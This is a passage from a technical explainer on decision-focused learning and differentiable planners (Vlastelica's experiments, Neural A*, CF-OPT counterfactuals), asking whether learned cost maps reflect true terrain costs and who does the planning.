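In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Vlastelica and colleagues did compare the learned values with the true ones. The experiment uses the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network receives the flags of several countries, drawn from a fixed set of 100. For each flag, it outputs a position on a globe, and an exact solver finds the shortest tour through these positions. The only label is the correct tour through the countries' capitals, so the network never receives a coordinate or a distance.

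A tour has no preferred orientation, so the network could place the capitals correctly relative to each other but rotate or mirror the whole globe. Vlastelica and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation or reflection that brought the learned positions closest to the real ones, then measured the remaining distances.

| Capitals per tour | Correct tours on new sets | Same, plain ResNet18 | Average error in position |
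|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | 1.9% | 69 km |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 19 km |
| 20 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 11 km |
| 40 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 58 km |

Two places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart, so even the largest of these errors is tiny by comparison. In this case, training on decisions alone recovered the quantities those decisions were based on.

This is largely because the network places the capitals on a sphere, where two numbers per capital, 200 in all, determine the 4,950 distances between the 100 capitals. If the network could choose each distance freely, many wrong choices would produce the right tours. For example, every tour enters and leaves each city once, so adding 1,000 km to Canberra's distance from every other capital would make all tours through Canberra 2,000 km longer and leave the shortest one the same. A network that outputs positions can't make this error, because no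 place on the globe is exactly 1,000 km farther from every other capital than Canberra is.

The sphere also fixes the scale. Doubling every distance on a flat map leaves the shortest tours unchanged, but capitals on a sphere of fixed radius can't all move apart in the same proportion. A map of the wrong size therefore also has the wrong shape, and eventually gives wrong tours.

This works only if the capitals are spread out. Vlastelica and colleagues found that training could get stuck with all the capitals crowded into a small patch of the globe. Such a patch is almost flat, so the network improved its tours as if on a flat map, and nothing in the loss pushed the capitals apart. To spread them out, the researchers added a repulsion term to the loss for part of the training, equal to the average of e^(−distance) over all pairs of capitals. The term contains no information about where any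 capital is, but using it means that the locations were not learned from the tours alone.

The flags also make the task easier than reading costs from a camera image. The test uses new combinations of the same 100 flags used in training. With 10,000 training tours, each flag appears in about 500 tours if there are five flags per tour, and in about 4,000 if there are 40. The network has to learn 100 positions, and each one appears in training with many different neighbours.

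Even in this favourable case, the accuracy of the decisions poorly predicts the accuracy of the positions. The network trained on five capitals had the best tour score but the largest error in position, probably because an error of 69 km rarely changes the best tour of five cities. When Vlastelica and colleagues replaced the exact solver with an approximate one, only 15.1 per cent of the tours through 40 capitals were correct. But the same solver got just 15.2 per cent right with the true positions, so the low score reflects the solver's weakness more than any error in what the network had learned.

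### Digits known only by their order

In a third experiment, Vlastelica and colleagues arranged images of handwritten digits in a square grid. The task is to divide the grid into pairs of neighbouring cells with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair is the two-digit number its digits form. The network assigns a number to each image, a fixed rule combines these numbers into pair costs, and a solver finds the best pairing. On new grids of 16 by 16 digits, 99 per cent of the pairings were optimal, compared with none for a plain ResNet18.

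Vlastelica and colleagues take the good results on new grids as a sign that the network learned the correct representation. They didn't compare its numbers with the digits, and the pairings can't fully determine those numbers. Suppose the network assigns 2d + 1 to every digit d, so that 4 becomes 9 and 6 becomes 13. The pair 46 then costs 10 · 9 + 13 = 103, which is 2 · 46 + 11. All the other pair costs also double and rise by 11. Since every pairing of the grid has the same number of pairs, the best one doesn't change. The pairings could therefore reveal at most the digits' order and relative spacing.

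### A right decision from a wrong slope

Training on decisions can get even the direction of a feature's effect on cost wrong. *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret* (Lawless and Zhou, 2022) revisits an example of this from Elmachtoub and Grigas, who proposed SPO+. Two edges connect the start to the goal, and a single feature predicts the cost of each. The true costs follow curves, but the model can only fit a straight line to each edge. Ordinary regression produces lines that follow the data reasonably well but cross in the wrong place, so the model switches edges at the wrong value of the feature. Training on decisions puts the crossing in the right place, but the line for the second edge slopes the opposite way from the true cost.

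As a made-up example, suppose one model predicts costs of 1 + 2x for the first edge and 3 + x for the second, where the feature x is the amount of rain. Another model predicts 7 − x and 9 − 2x. In both models, the first cost minus the second is x − 2, so they always choose the same edge, which is the first when x is below 2. But rain raises both costs in the first model and lowers both in the second.

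Only the difference between the two edges' predicted costs affects the choice, so these models have the same decision loss. They also have the same SPO+ loss in this example. Although the training data for SPO+ include the true costs, its loss here depends on the predictions only through that difference. An engineer who plotted the second model's costs would conclude that rain improves the roads, and testing the model's decisions would not correct this mistake. Lawless and Zhou propose a reweighted regression partly to keep the learned lines closer to the true costs.

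### When better predictions give worse decisions

A model can also predict costs more accurately yet choose worse routes. Mo Liu's 2026 tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, which shares its title with the earlier survey, gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, and is above 1 when x is less than about 1 and below 1 otherwise. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the data well but doesn't fall below 1 until x reaches 4, so relying on it means taking the higher-cost route whenever x is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses 1 at the right point, and the choices based on it are nearly optimal.

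Liu also considers raising the cost of the second route by 5 wherever x is less than 1. That route already had the higher cost there, so the best decisions stay the same. Someone who learned costs from these decisions could not detect the change.

Accurate costs limit how bad a plan can be. For paths, Liu's bound on the regret is the largest error in any cell's cost times the number of cells in which the chosen path and the best path differ. If every cost is within 0.5 of the truth and the two paths differ in six cells, the chosen path costs at most 3 more than the best. But a good plan doesn't limit how wrong the costs can be. If two routes have true costs of 5 and 4, predictions of 50 and 4 still lead to the right choice despite an error of 45, while predictions of 4.4 and 4.6 lead to the wrong one with errors of only 0.6.

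Liu adds that if all the errors grow in proportion, the regret never falls. Better predictions can therefore lead to worse decisions only if the pattern of errors changes, as it does when a model too simple to be accurate everywhere reduces its error in one place by increasing it in another. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) shows that more data doesn't solve this problem, because training on squared error can still miss a model in the same class that has lower regret.

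Experiments by Lawless and Zhou are consistent with the earlier point that this conflict fades as models become more flexible. When they generated linear costs on a 5 by 5 grid, plain linear regression had almost no regret. With random forests, which can fit curves, giving more weight to the examples that mattered for decisions usually made little difference.

### Prediction error and regret on the same benchmark

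*PyEPO* measures both regret and the error in predicted costs for shortest paths on a grid of 5 by 5 nodes with 40 edges. Linear models predict the costs, which are noisy and strongly non-linear. SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young loss achieved low regret, especially with 1,000 training examples rather than 100, but they predicted costs less accurately than methods trained on the costs directly. The Fenchel-Young loss, which never uses the true costs, had a considerably larger cost error than SPO+. Blackbox differentiation, trained here on the regret, did so much worse on both measures that *PyEPO* omits it from the plots.

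*PyEPO* found that the prediction errors of SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young loss came mainly from shifts in scale. If all costs are too high by the same factor, a reader can still tell which edges have higher costs and by what ratio. The large errors are therefore less damaging to a cost map than they look, but some of the error may have other causes, and the benchmark doesn't report how much remains after rescaling.

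The designers also added the prediction error to the training loss. With enough weight on this term, the learned costs became about as accurate as those from linear regression, and the regret of SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young loss hardly changed. Learned costs can therefore be accurate while regret stays low. But calculating the prediction error requires the true costs, which an expert's paths don't provide.

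*A Surrogate Objective Framework for Prediction+Optimization with Soft Constraints* (2021) reports a similar pattern for another decision-focused method. The method's regret was about as low as that of its competitors, but its prediction error was far larger, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The error was much higher in problems without a soft constraint, which is a rule the solver may break for a penalty. This is probably again because the scale of the predictions is free unless they have to be weighed against a penalty fixed in advance.

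### What separates the faithful cases

Both networks learned from decisions, but the first placed the capitals close to their true positions, while the one in the two-edge example learned the wrong slope. Each capital has a single position that must work in hundreds of different tours, and restricting positions to a sphere rules out most wrong answers. In the two-edge example, the model always makes the same comparison, so nothing constrains either edge's cost on its own. A straight line also can't fit the true costs.

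The Warcraft maps lie between these cases, though closer to the capitals. A few terrain types recur on thousands of maps in different combinations, the network is flexible enough to give each type its own cost, and the expert is always right. But nothing in the task fixes the scale of the costs, as the sphere does for the capitals. In a route planner, known costs could fix the scale. Suppose one route includes a toll of 6, which the planner adds to the learned road costs. If the network doubled all its road costs, the toll would count half as much relative to the roads, and some plans would change.

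These conditions apply to each cost separately, so a map can have nearly correct costs for asphalt and gravel, which drivers often have to choose between, but a very inaccurate cost for a ditch that they all avoid.

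## Does the planner do the planning, or the network before it?

Nothing in the architecture ensures that the network only estimates the cost of each cell and leaves the choice of route to the planner. Reading a cost map as a description of terrain assumes this division. A network that receives the whole map, the start and the goal could work out the route itself, then give low costs to the cells on it and high costs to the rest. The planner would return that route because it has the lowest total cost, and the cost map would show which route the network had chosen but not why.

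How likely the network is to do some of the planning depends partly on the training loss. If the loss compares only the planned path with the expert's, correct terrain costs are enough to bring it to zero, so the network gains little by planning too. For other losses, correct terrain costs are not enough.

### A cost map that steers the search

A* (pronounced "A star") is a faster variant of Dijkstra's algorithm. At each step, it examines the cell with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost from the start and the heuristic h estimates the remaining cost to the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm uses g alone. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* still returns a lowest-cost path, usually after examining fewer cells.

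*Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues, 2020) makes the A\* algorithm differentiable, so that the network supplying its costs can be trained through the search. This cost network receives a map and a second layer marking the start and goal. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every cell, and these numbers form the guidance map. The search then adds up these guidance costs instead of true costs.

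To make the search differentiable, they store its state in grids of zeros and ones, one for the cells that the search has reached but not yet examined (the open list) and one for the cells it has examined (the closed list). Each round of the search then consists of ordinary arithmetic:

1. Give every open cell the weight e^(−(g + h)/τ), where τ is a constant, and divide by the sum of the weights. Examine the cell with the largest weight.
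2. Find its eight neighbours with a convolution, and discard obstacles and cells that are already on a list.
3. Set the g of each new neighbour to the g of the examined cell plus the neighbour's own guidance cost. If a neighbour is already open, keep the lower of its old and new g.

The choice in step 1 is all or nothing, so its true gradient is zero. The backward pass therefore uses the weights in place of the choice. Suppose two open cells have g + h of 10 and 11 on a map 32 cells wide, where Yonetani and colleagues set τ to √32, about 5.7. The search examines only the first cell, but the backward pass treats the choice as 54 per cent the first cell and 46 per cent the second. A small rise in the first cell's guidance cost shifts these shares, which gives the network a gradient for every round of the search, whereas blackbox differentiation can use only the final output of each solve.

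The loss is the difference between the closed list and the expert's path, averaged over all cells. It penalizes path cells that the search missed, and also every cell the search examined off the path, even if the final route is perfect.

This second penalty gives the network a reason to misstate the terrain. Take the nine-cell grid from the first section and suppose that its costs are the true ones:

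```
1  2  1
1  5  1
1  1  1
```

Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with a heuristic of zero, finds the best route down the left side and along the bottom. It also examines at least the top middle and top right cells, because reaching them costs less than reaching the goal. The true costs therefore give a loss of at least 2/9. If the network raises the cost of the top middle cell from 2 to 9, the search examines only the five cells of the route and the loss is zero, so the less accurate map gets the better score.

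### What Neural A* gains from its guidance maps

In most of their experiments, Yonetani and colleagues used binary maps, on which every free cell costs 1 and obstacles are impassable. The true costs are known before training starts, and plain A* would always find a shortest path. The network is there to reduce search effort. If it assigns different guidance costs to two free cells, the difference can't describe the terrain, because both cells have the same true cost.

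In the paper's examples, the network gave high costs to obstacle regions that form dead ends and low costs to bypasses and shortcuts. In two runs on one map with a U-shaped obstacle, the network blocked the obstacle's entrance with high guidance costs when the obstacle lay between the start and the goal, but left it open when the goal was inside. One would expect the planner, rather than the network, to decide whether a dead end is worth entering.

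The table compares Neural A* with a version that has the same network, inputs and loss but trains by blackbox differentiation. For each, it gives the percentage of routes that were shortest paths and the average percentage of search steps saved compared with plain A*.

| Test maps | Neural A*: shortest | Neural A*: steps saved | Blackbox: shortest | Blackbox: steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight obstacle types, 32 by 32 | 87.7 | 40.1 | 62.7 | 42.0 |
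| Four such maps joined, 64 by 64 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 31.2 | 52.0 |
| City maps, 64 by 64 | 73.5 | 37.6 | 54.4 | 40.0 |

By these measures, plain A* would score 100 and 0. When Neural A* missed the shortest path, its route was usually only slightly longer, since the shortest path was on average at least 98 per cent as long as the one it found. On maps of 256 by 256 cells, the guidance map cut the time to plan each journey from 0.78 to 0.15 seconds, including the time to run the network. This trade-off suits someone who needs routes quickly, but the guidance map does not reliably show what the terrain is like.

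A* may return a route that isn't the lowest-cost one on its own guidance map, because its heuristic can overestimate the remaining cost. The heuristic counts at least 1 for every remaining step, while a guidance cost is at most 1 and often less. An engineer therefore can't verify the plan by adding up guidance costs.

The search still does part of the planning. It never enters a known obstacle and doesn't stop before reaching the goal, so Neural A* always finds a valid route if there is one. A value iteration network has no such guarantee, and found a valid route for only 31 per cent of the journeys on the 32 by 32 maps.

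Yonetani and colleagues also trained Neural A* on overhead images of outdoor scenes, using the paths pedestrians had walked as the expert paths. These scenes have no true costs, and the aim was to predict each walker's path. The average gap between predicted and actual paths (the chamfer distance) was 16.1 for Neural A* and 152.2 for the blackbox version. At locations absent from training, the gaps were 37.4 and 134.3. The predictions often followed roads, so the network had learned something about the scene. But it also received each walker's start and end points, and each training image came with a single path. A low cost along a road may therefore mean that the road is easy to walk on, or that the network predicted this walker would take it.

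### Separating the costs from the guidance

Archetti, Cannici and Matteucci (2021), in *Neural Weighted A\**, object that training on the examined cells teaches the network shortcuts that speed up the search but may make its paths inaccurate. They divide the task between two networks. One receives only the image and outputs costs between 1 and 10. The other also receives the goal, and outputs a number n between 0 and 1 for each cell, which adjusts the heuristic:

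h = (1 + ε · n) · h₀.

Here h₀ is a standard heuristic that never overestimates, and the user sets ε and can change it at any time after training. Cells with a high n look farther from the goal than they are, so the search examines them later.

Training runs two searches. The first uses blackbox differentiation to compare the planned path with the expert's, and corrects only the costs. The second uses the method of Yonetani and colleagues to compare the cells it examined with the expert's path, and corrects only the heuristic. Archetti and colleagues block the gradient between the two so that the goal does not influence the costs.

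When ε is 0, the second network has no effect, and the plan is the lowest-cost route on a map produced without the start or goal as input. On Warcraft maps of 12 by 12 cells, these plans had the lowest possible true cost to within rounding, and the search examined 68 cells. With ε at 4, the plans' true cost was 3 per cent above the minimum, and the search examined 27 cells. With ε at 14, it was 15 per cent above the minimum, and the search examined 12 cells.

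The parameter ε therefore also controls how much of the decision the cost map can explain. The theory guarantees that a plan's total on the cost map is at most 1 + ε times the lowest total. This is a tight limit when ε is 0.1, but when ε is 14 it allows a total 15 times the lowest. An engineer who uses a large ε needs to see both the cost map and the second map, a guidance map like that of Neural A*, to understand the route.

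### A goal that the planner did not choose

A network can also do part of the planning by choosing the planner's goal. In the game Chaser, the position network of the neuro-algorithmic policy picks an intermediate goal, and the planner only finds the path to it.

Suppose there are orbs to the left and to the right, and the position network picks a goal on the left. The displayed route can explain why the agent goes round a spider and not through it, but not why the agent goes left, because the planner only searched for a route to that goal. An engineer could rerun the planner with a goal on the right and might find that this route costs 4 while the chosen one costs 6. This wouldn't show that the policy made a mistake, or even that it preferred the higher cost, because the position network doesn't choose a goal by comparing these totals. It assigns each cell a probability of being the goal,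 so the engineer can see whether a cell on the right was a close second. But these probabilities are as hard to explain as the outputs of any network that outputs actions directly.

Vlastelica and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The goal predictor handles high-level strategy and the planner works out the detailed route, so a shorter planning horizon leaves more of the problem to the goal predictor. They advise a horizon long enough to cover the difficult parts, such as a detour round a future danger or a dead end in a maze. With a horizon of two or three steps, the goal predictor would almost be choosing the move, and the displayed plan would explain almost nothing.

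In the other games, they also tested a version of the policy that received the true start and goal, which shows how much the position network's errors reduce success. They left Chaser out because true goals are not well defined there, so the goal network's choices can't be checked against true goals in the game where that network has the most influence.

### Planning found in networks that have no planner

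A cost network can draw a route only if networks of this kind can find one. Research on Sokoban suggests that they can. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, with neither a planner nor a model of the game built in. The agent is a recurrent network, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before each move, and it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would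 next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given the picture of the level instead, so the network had worked out much of its future route before moving.

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They altered the activations so that the squares of the short route read as "never stepped on" and the first square of the long route read as part of the path. Depending on the layer, the agent then completed the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of similar size. The same intervention on a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

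*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network of the same design builds its plans. It reports that 59 of the network's 96 channels (grids of activations, one number per square) hold the planned paths of the agent and the boxes. In many of these channels, a high value at a square represents a planned move from that square in a particular direction, such as right. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels.

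The paths start as short segments beside the boxes and the targets. At each pass, the network's convolutions extend every segment by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to help the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They did this by strengthening the extending convolutions by a factor of 1.4.

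Channels like these are very close to a drawn route. If a cost network contained them, one more layer could subtract their values from a constant to produce a cost map with a strip of low costs from start to goal, which Dijkstra's algorithm would follow.

This remains an inference, because neither study examined a cost network. The Sokoban agents had no separate planner, so they had to plan internally. They also reuse their layers at every step, unlike the ResNet18 in the neuro-algorithmic policy. However, Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a 24-block residual network without recurrence, where the probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block. The evidence was weaker in Mini PacMan, a game with moving ghosts, and the researchers were unsure what the agent's activations represented. So networks can plan, at least on small grids, but each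 cost network has to be tested to find out whether it does.

### Withholding the start and the goal

A network can't work out the route if its input doesn't include the start and goal. The simplest check is therefore to remove them and retrain the network. When Yonetani and colleagues did this on their 32 by 32 maps, the share of paths that were shortest fell from 87.7 to 67.0 per cent, and the share of search steps saved fell from 40.1 to 36.8 per cent.

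Weighted A*, a classical method that gives the heuristic more influence and involves no learning, found shortest paths in 68.4 per cent of cases and saved 35.8 per cent of the steps. The guidance map was no better than this without the start and goal, so practically all of its advantage came from including them.

The check works only if the starts and goals vary. In the original Warcraft experiment, every path ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the network could learn the endpoints without receiving them as input. Archetti and colleagues drew new starts and goals at random for each map and trained a blackbox network that received only the image. Its plans still had the lowest possible cost to within rounding. In this version, the planner must have found the routes, because the network had no information about where they started or ended.

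### Keeping the map and changing the journey

The second check needs no new training. The engineer keeps the cost map computed for one journey and has the planner use it for another. If the map holds true terrain costs, it should work equally well for both. In the nine-cell grid with the top middle cell raised to 9, suppose the goal moves to the top right corner. On this map the direct route along the top costs 11, so the planner goes round the bottom for 7, even though the direct route's true cost is only 4.

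Archetti and colleagues ran a form of this check by moving the start at random and keeping the goal fixed. The table gives their results on the Warcraft maps. The first two rows are versions of Neural A* with the heuristic scaled so that it doesn't overestimate the remaining cost. A cost ratio of 1.00 means the plans had the lowest possible true cost.

| Method | Cost ratio, original start | Cost ratio, new start | Cells examined, original start | Cells examined, new start |
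|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural A*, given start and goal | 1.04 | 1.17 | 13.1 | 22.5 |
| Neural A*, given goal only | 1.12 | 1.11 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Neural Weighted A*, ε = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4 | 69.0 |

Of the two Neural A* versions, the one whose network received the start did better on the original journey and worse on the new one. The excess cost of its plans rose from 4 to 17 per cent, and the search examined 70 per cent more cells. This makes sense only if the planner reused the old guidance map, since a network that received the new start should have done about as well as before. The cost ratio also rose on larger maps from a Pokémon game, from 1.11 to 1.24. These guidance maps evidently contained a good part of the route.

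Moving the goal would be a harder test of Neural Weighted A*, because its heuristic network receives the goal and its cost network does not. A new goal should therefore spoil the heuristic but leave the cost map as good as before. Archetti and colleagues didn't include this test.

### Restricting what the network can see

The last check limits how much of the image can affect each cost. A network that computes each cost from only the cells within three steps in every direction can detect water or a very small dead end, but it can't compare two routes across a 30-by-30-cell map. If the plans stay good under this limit, the planner must be making the long-range choices.

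Yonetani and colleagues note that their guidance costs depend only on a limited surrounding area, but they didn't vary its size. The original Warcraft network used only the first five layers of ResNet18, so by design each of its costs also depended on a small area. By a rough calculation from the standard dimensions of those layers, that area was about six cells wide, yet nearly all of the plans on the 30 by 30 maps were optimal. This is better evidence that the planner does the planning than withholding the start and goal from the network could provide on these maps, since every journey ran between the same two corners and the network could have learned them.

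The cost network of the neuro-algorithmic policy keeps many more layers, enough to take in a whole ProcGen frame, which shows both the agent and any visible goal. The predicted costs in Crash Jewel Hunt followed the boxes, which suggests that the network was tracking obstacles and not just drawing the fox's route, but Vlastelica and colleagues report none of the three checks. Narrowing the network's view would be hard to interpret in their games, because it would miss boxes several cells away and the success rate would drop whether or not it had been drawing routes. A more informative check would be to paint the fox and the jewel out of the cost network's frames and retrain it, while the position network still used the full frames. The cost network's frames would then show all the boxes, but not where the fox was or where it had to go.

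## Can one find out why a route was chosen?

Even when such checks show that the planner does the planning, an engineer may want to know why it chose one route over another. Given the costs, arithmetic answers this exactly. Explaining the choice in terms of the camera image also requires explaining how the cost network turned that image into costs. In both cases, a common answer is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the costs or the image that would have led the policy to choose differently.

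### Starting from the costs

On the nine-cell grid, the lower route costs 5 and the upper route costs 6. Raising the bottom middle cell from 1 to 2 would make them tie. So would adding 1 to either of the other two cells that only the lower route uses, or subtracting 1 from any of the three that only the upper route uses. The engineer therefore knows how large a change is needed, but has at least six ways to make it.

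Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) distinguish three kinds of counterfactual in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*. In each, the person asking first names a set of favoured solutions. To ask why a policy's route starts with a move down and not right, for example, they could name all routes that start with a move to the right.

- A weak counterfactual puts at least one favoured route among the lowest-cost routes. Raising the bottom middle cell to 2 is enough, but the planner might still return the lower route, because the two tie.
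- A strong counterfactual leaves only favoured routes among the lowest-cost ones. The bottom middle cell then has to cost more than 2.
- A relative counterfactual doesn't require a favoured route to be the best. Its total under the changed costs only has to be at most α times the present best total, where the person asking chooses α. If α is 1, the upper route must come down to 5, for instance by lowering the top middle cell from 2 to 1. If α is 1.2, the upper route already qualifies and nothing has to change.

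The strong kind has no smallest change on this grid, because any value above 2 works but 2 itself does not. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by allowing only whole numbers, so the smallest value that works is 3.

How hard it is to find a counterfactual depends on what may change. If the question names one route and only the costs can change, finding one is the inverse shortest path problem of Burton and Toint, which standard software solves quickly. If any of several routes is acceptable, each has its own cone of suitable costs. Kurtz and colleagues show that the combined region can then have gaps, which makes the nearest point harder to find. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) prove in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, the closest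 weak counterfactual either leaves the costs unchanged or makes a favoured solution tie with another. This is why the smallest change on the grid ends exactly at 2.

Changes to the rules of the problem are much harder to handle than changes to its costs. Suppose a car has limited fuel, and a driver asks how much less fuel it would have to use on certain roads for another route to be best. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that, for general integer problems, even deciding whether such a change exists belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than ordinary integer optimization. Their exact methods took up to a few hours on packing problems with at most 40 items. A policy that changes only its costs from one image to the next avoids this difficulty, as long as the question is also about costs.

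Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, express the changes as changes in terrain type. They used a model of a university campus with 4,935 graph nodes, in which each metre of a robot's route counts as 1 unit on easy ground and 8 on hard ground such as stairs. A user draws a path and asks why the planner didn't choose it. The program then finds the smallest number of map patches whose terrain type would have to change for the planner to choose that path. In one case, 14 patches making up two staircases would have to become easy ground.

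Their faster method keeps a list of rival paths. It changes the terrain until the user's path costs no more than any path on the list, then runs the planner on the new map. If the planner finds a better path, the program adds it to the list and repeats the process. Sometimes no change to the terrain can make the user's path the best one, for example when it is a very long detour. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) answer similar questions about road networks, with explanations that can refer to closures, one-way streets, speed limits and congestion.

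People set the costs in all of these examples. When a network has learned the costs, the calculation is just as exact, but the size of the answer means less. Training with blackbox differentiation, for example, can produce costs that differ by 0.4 between two routes whether the true difference is 8 or 0.1, so a small change that makes the routes tie doesn't show that the choice was close.

### Is the planner opaque too?

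In *CF-OPT*, Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) describe a network followed by a solver as "two opaque layers". They think the solver, typically a complex black box, needs explaining as well as the network. Kurtz and colleagues likewise consider the standard algorithms for linear problems too hard to explain to a non-expert.

But a person doesn't need to follow an algorithm's steps to check its answer. For a shortest path, the check is simple. Write in each cell the lowest total from there to the goal, including the cell's own cost:

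```
5  5  3
4  7  2
3  2  1
```

The number in the goal cell must equal that cell's cost. Everywhere else, a cell's number must be no larger than its own cost plus the number in any neighbouring cell. If these conditions hold, each move lowers the number by at most the cost of the current cell, so every route from the top left corner costs at least 5. The planner's route costs 5, so no route costs less.

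Anyone can make these comparisons without knowing how Dijkstra's algorithm works. One of the methods of Brandão and colleagues includes conditions of the same kind. A grid of 50 cells with five actions and ten time steps, as in the neuro-algorithmic policy, requires at most 2,250 comparisons, which a short program can make almost instantly.

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues' description of solvers as "opaque" is too harsh for a policy that runs Dijkstra's algorithm. The word better fits solvers for the packing problems they also cover, because for integer problems in general, nobody knows a comparably short proof that a solution is the best one.

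Goerigk and colleagues warn that optimality "can give a false sense of explainability", partly because different people could model the same real problem with different constraints, objectives or estimates, and each model could have a different best solution. The check doesn't answer this objection, because the comparisons above take the nine costs and the permitted moves as given.

### Starting from the image

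An engineer who wants to know where the costs came from can ask how the image would have to differ for the policy to take another route. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, introduced explanations of this kind for pipelines based on simpler prediction methods, such as random forests. CF-OPT extends them to any differentiable network followed by a solver with a linear objective. It looks for the closest image that meets one of three conditions:

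- In a relative explanation, a chosen alternative route costs no more than the original route.
- In an absolute explanation, the alternative route has the lowest cost of all routes.
- In an ε-explanation, the original route costs at least 1 + ε times as much as the best route. The engineer doesn't have to name an alternative.

"Relative" here does not mean what Kurtz and colleagues mean by it. Suppose that on some altered image the original route costs 9, the alternative costs 8 and a third route costs 7. This image is a relative explanation, because 8 is less than 9, but not an absolute one, because the third route costs even less. It is also an ε-explanation for any ε up to about 0.29, since 9 is about 1.29 times 7.

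The search starts from the original image and uses gradient descent, but it changes the image and leaves the network's weights alone. Let e be the amount by which the current image misses the condition. For an absolute explanation, e is the cost of the alternative route minus the cost of the best route. The search lowers

distance from the original image + λ · e + (ρ/2) · e²,

where ρ is a fixed positive number. The number λ acts as a price on missing the condition. It starts at zero and rises at every step while e is positive, so the search can't settle on an image that is close to the original but doesn't meet the condition.

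Unlike training, this search needs no substitute gradient, because e is a difference between two totals and changes as soon as the costs do. The gradient of e with respect to the costs is the alternative path minus the best path. Descent lowers the costs that only the alternative uses and raises those that only the best path uses. Ordinary backpropagation then converts these cost changes into changes to the image.

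The planner has to run once per step for absolute and ε-explanations, while relative explanations don't need it. The network makes the problem non-convex, so the search may stop at an image that is only the closest in its neighbourhood, and a smaller change may exist.

### Changes too small to see

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues tested CF-OPT on the Warcraft maps. When the search could change the pixels freely, it found images that looked like the originals but led to different routes. They had to magnify the differences ten times to make them visible in print. They conclude that for high-dimensional inputs, such naive counterfactuals are equivalent to adversarial attacks, which are imperceptible changes to an image meant to make a network fail.

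A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each map has 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 27,648 values in total. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and changing any one of them changes the cost difference between two routes by a hundredth as much. Shifting every value by 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, would then change the difference by up to 1.1, which would be enough to change the plan on the nine-cell grid.

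The planner is fixed, so these invisible changes must have altered the costs. A cost map can therefore look sensible, with high costs on mountains and low costs on grass, while the network responds to patterns that no person would notice. The resemblance between the costs and the terrain shows how the network treats that image, but not that it uses the features a person would use or that it would give nearly the same costs to an image that looks the same.

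Displaying the cost map might expose an attack that gave a patch of grass the cost of a mountain. But when two routes are nearly tied, slightly changing the costs of several cells is enough to switch the route, and the map would still look normal. Some training methods leave weak margins between routes, which makes such near-ties more likely.

### Keeping the altered image plausible

CF-OPT searches only among images that resemble real maps, so that people can interpret the explanations it finds. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses each map into 64 numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The search changes the numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image that the decoder can produce.

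Not every code produces a realistic map. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, and lists of 64 random numbers from that distribution nearly all have a length close to 8. Theory predicts that 84.4 per cent of codes will be within 1 of the expected length, and Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues measured 84.8 per cent for their training maps. They therefore add a penalty to the search,

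β · (length of the code − 8)²,

where β sets its strength. A more familiar penalty, β times the squared length, pulls codes towards zero, where hardly any real map lies. As β grew, the total loss of the explanations rose steeply with the familiar penalty and hardly changed with the new one. Part of this difference is built in, because the loss includes the penalty, and a typical code of length 8 already adds 64β under the familiar version.

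The autoencoder can itself change the route before the search has altered anything, because a decoded map may look right but lead the cost network to predict different costs. To counter this, a cost-aware loss adds a term to the autoencoder's training loss, equal to α times the squared difference between the costs predicted from the original map and from the decoded one.

On 1,000 test maps, a larger α made the original route a better choice on the reconstructed map. Values of α up to 2 also made the reconstructed images more accurate. In 50 searches for absolute explanations, an α of at least 0.5 gave clearly better results than smaller values.

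Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also devised a test to separate plausible explanations from adversarial ones. They pass each altered image through the autoencoder and calculate the regret of its route under the costs of the reconstructed image. Compression tends to remove an invisible disturbance, so the route it produced now has high regret, while the route produced by a visible change such as a redrawn mountain remains a good one because the change survives. On 40 explanations of each type, this test separated the two better than the usual test, which measures only how much the image changes. Increasing the penalty β also improved the plausible explanations by this measure.

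### What the altered maps explain

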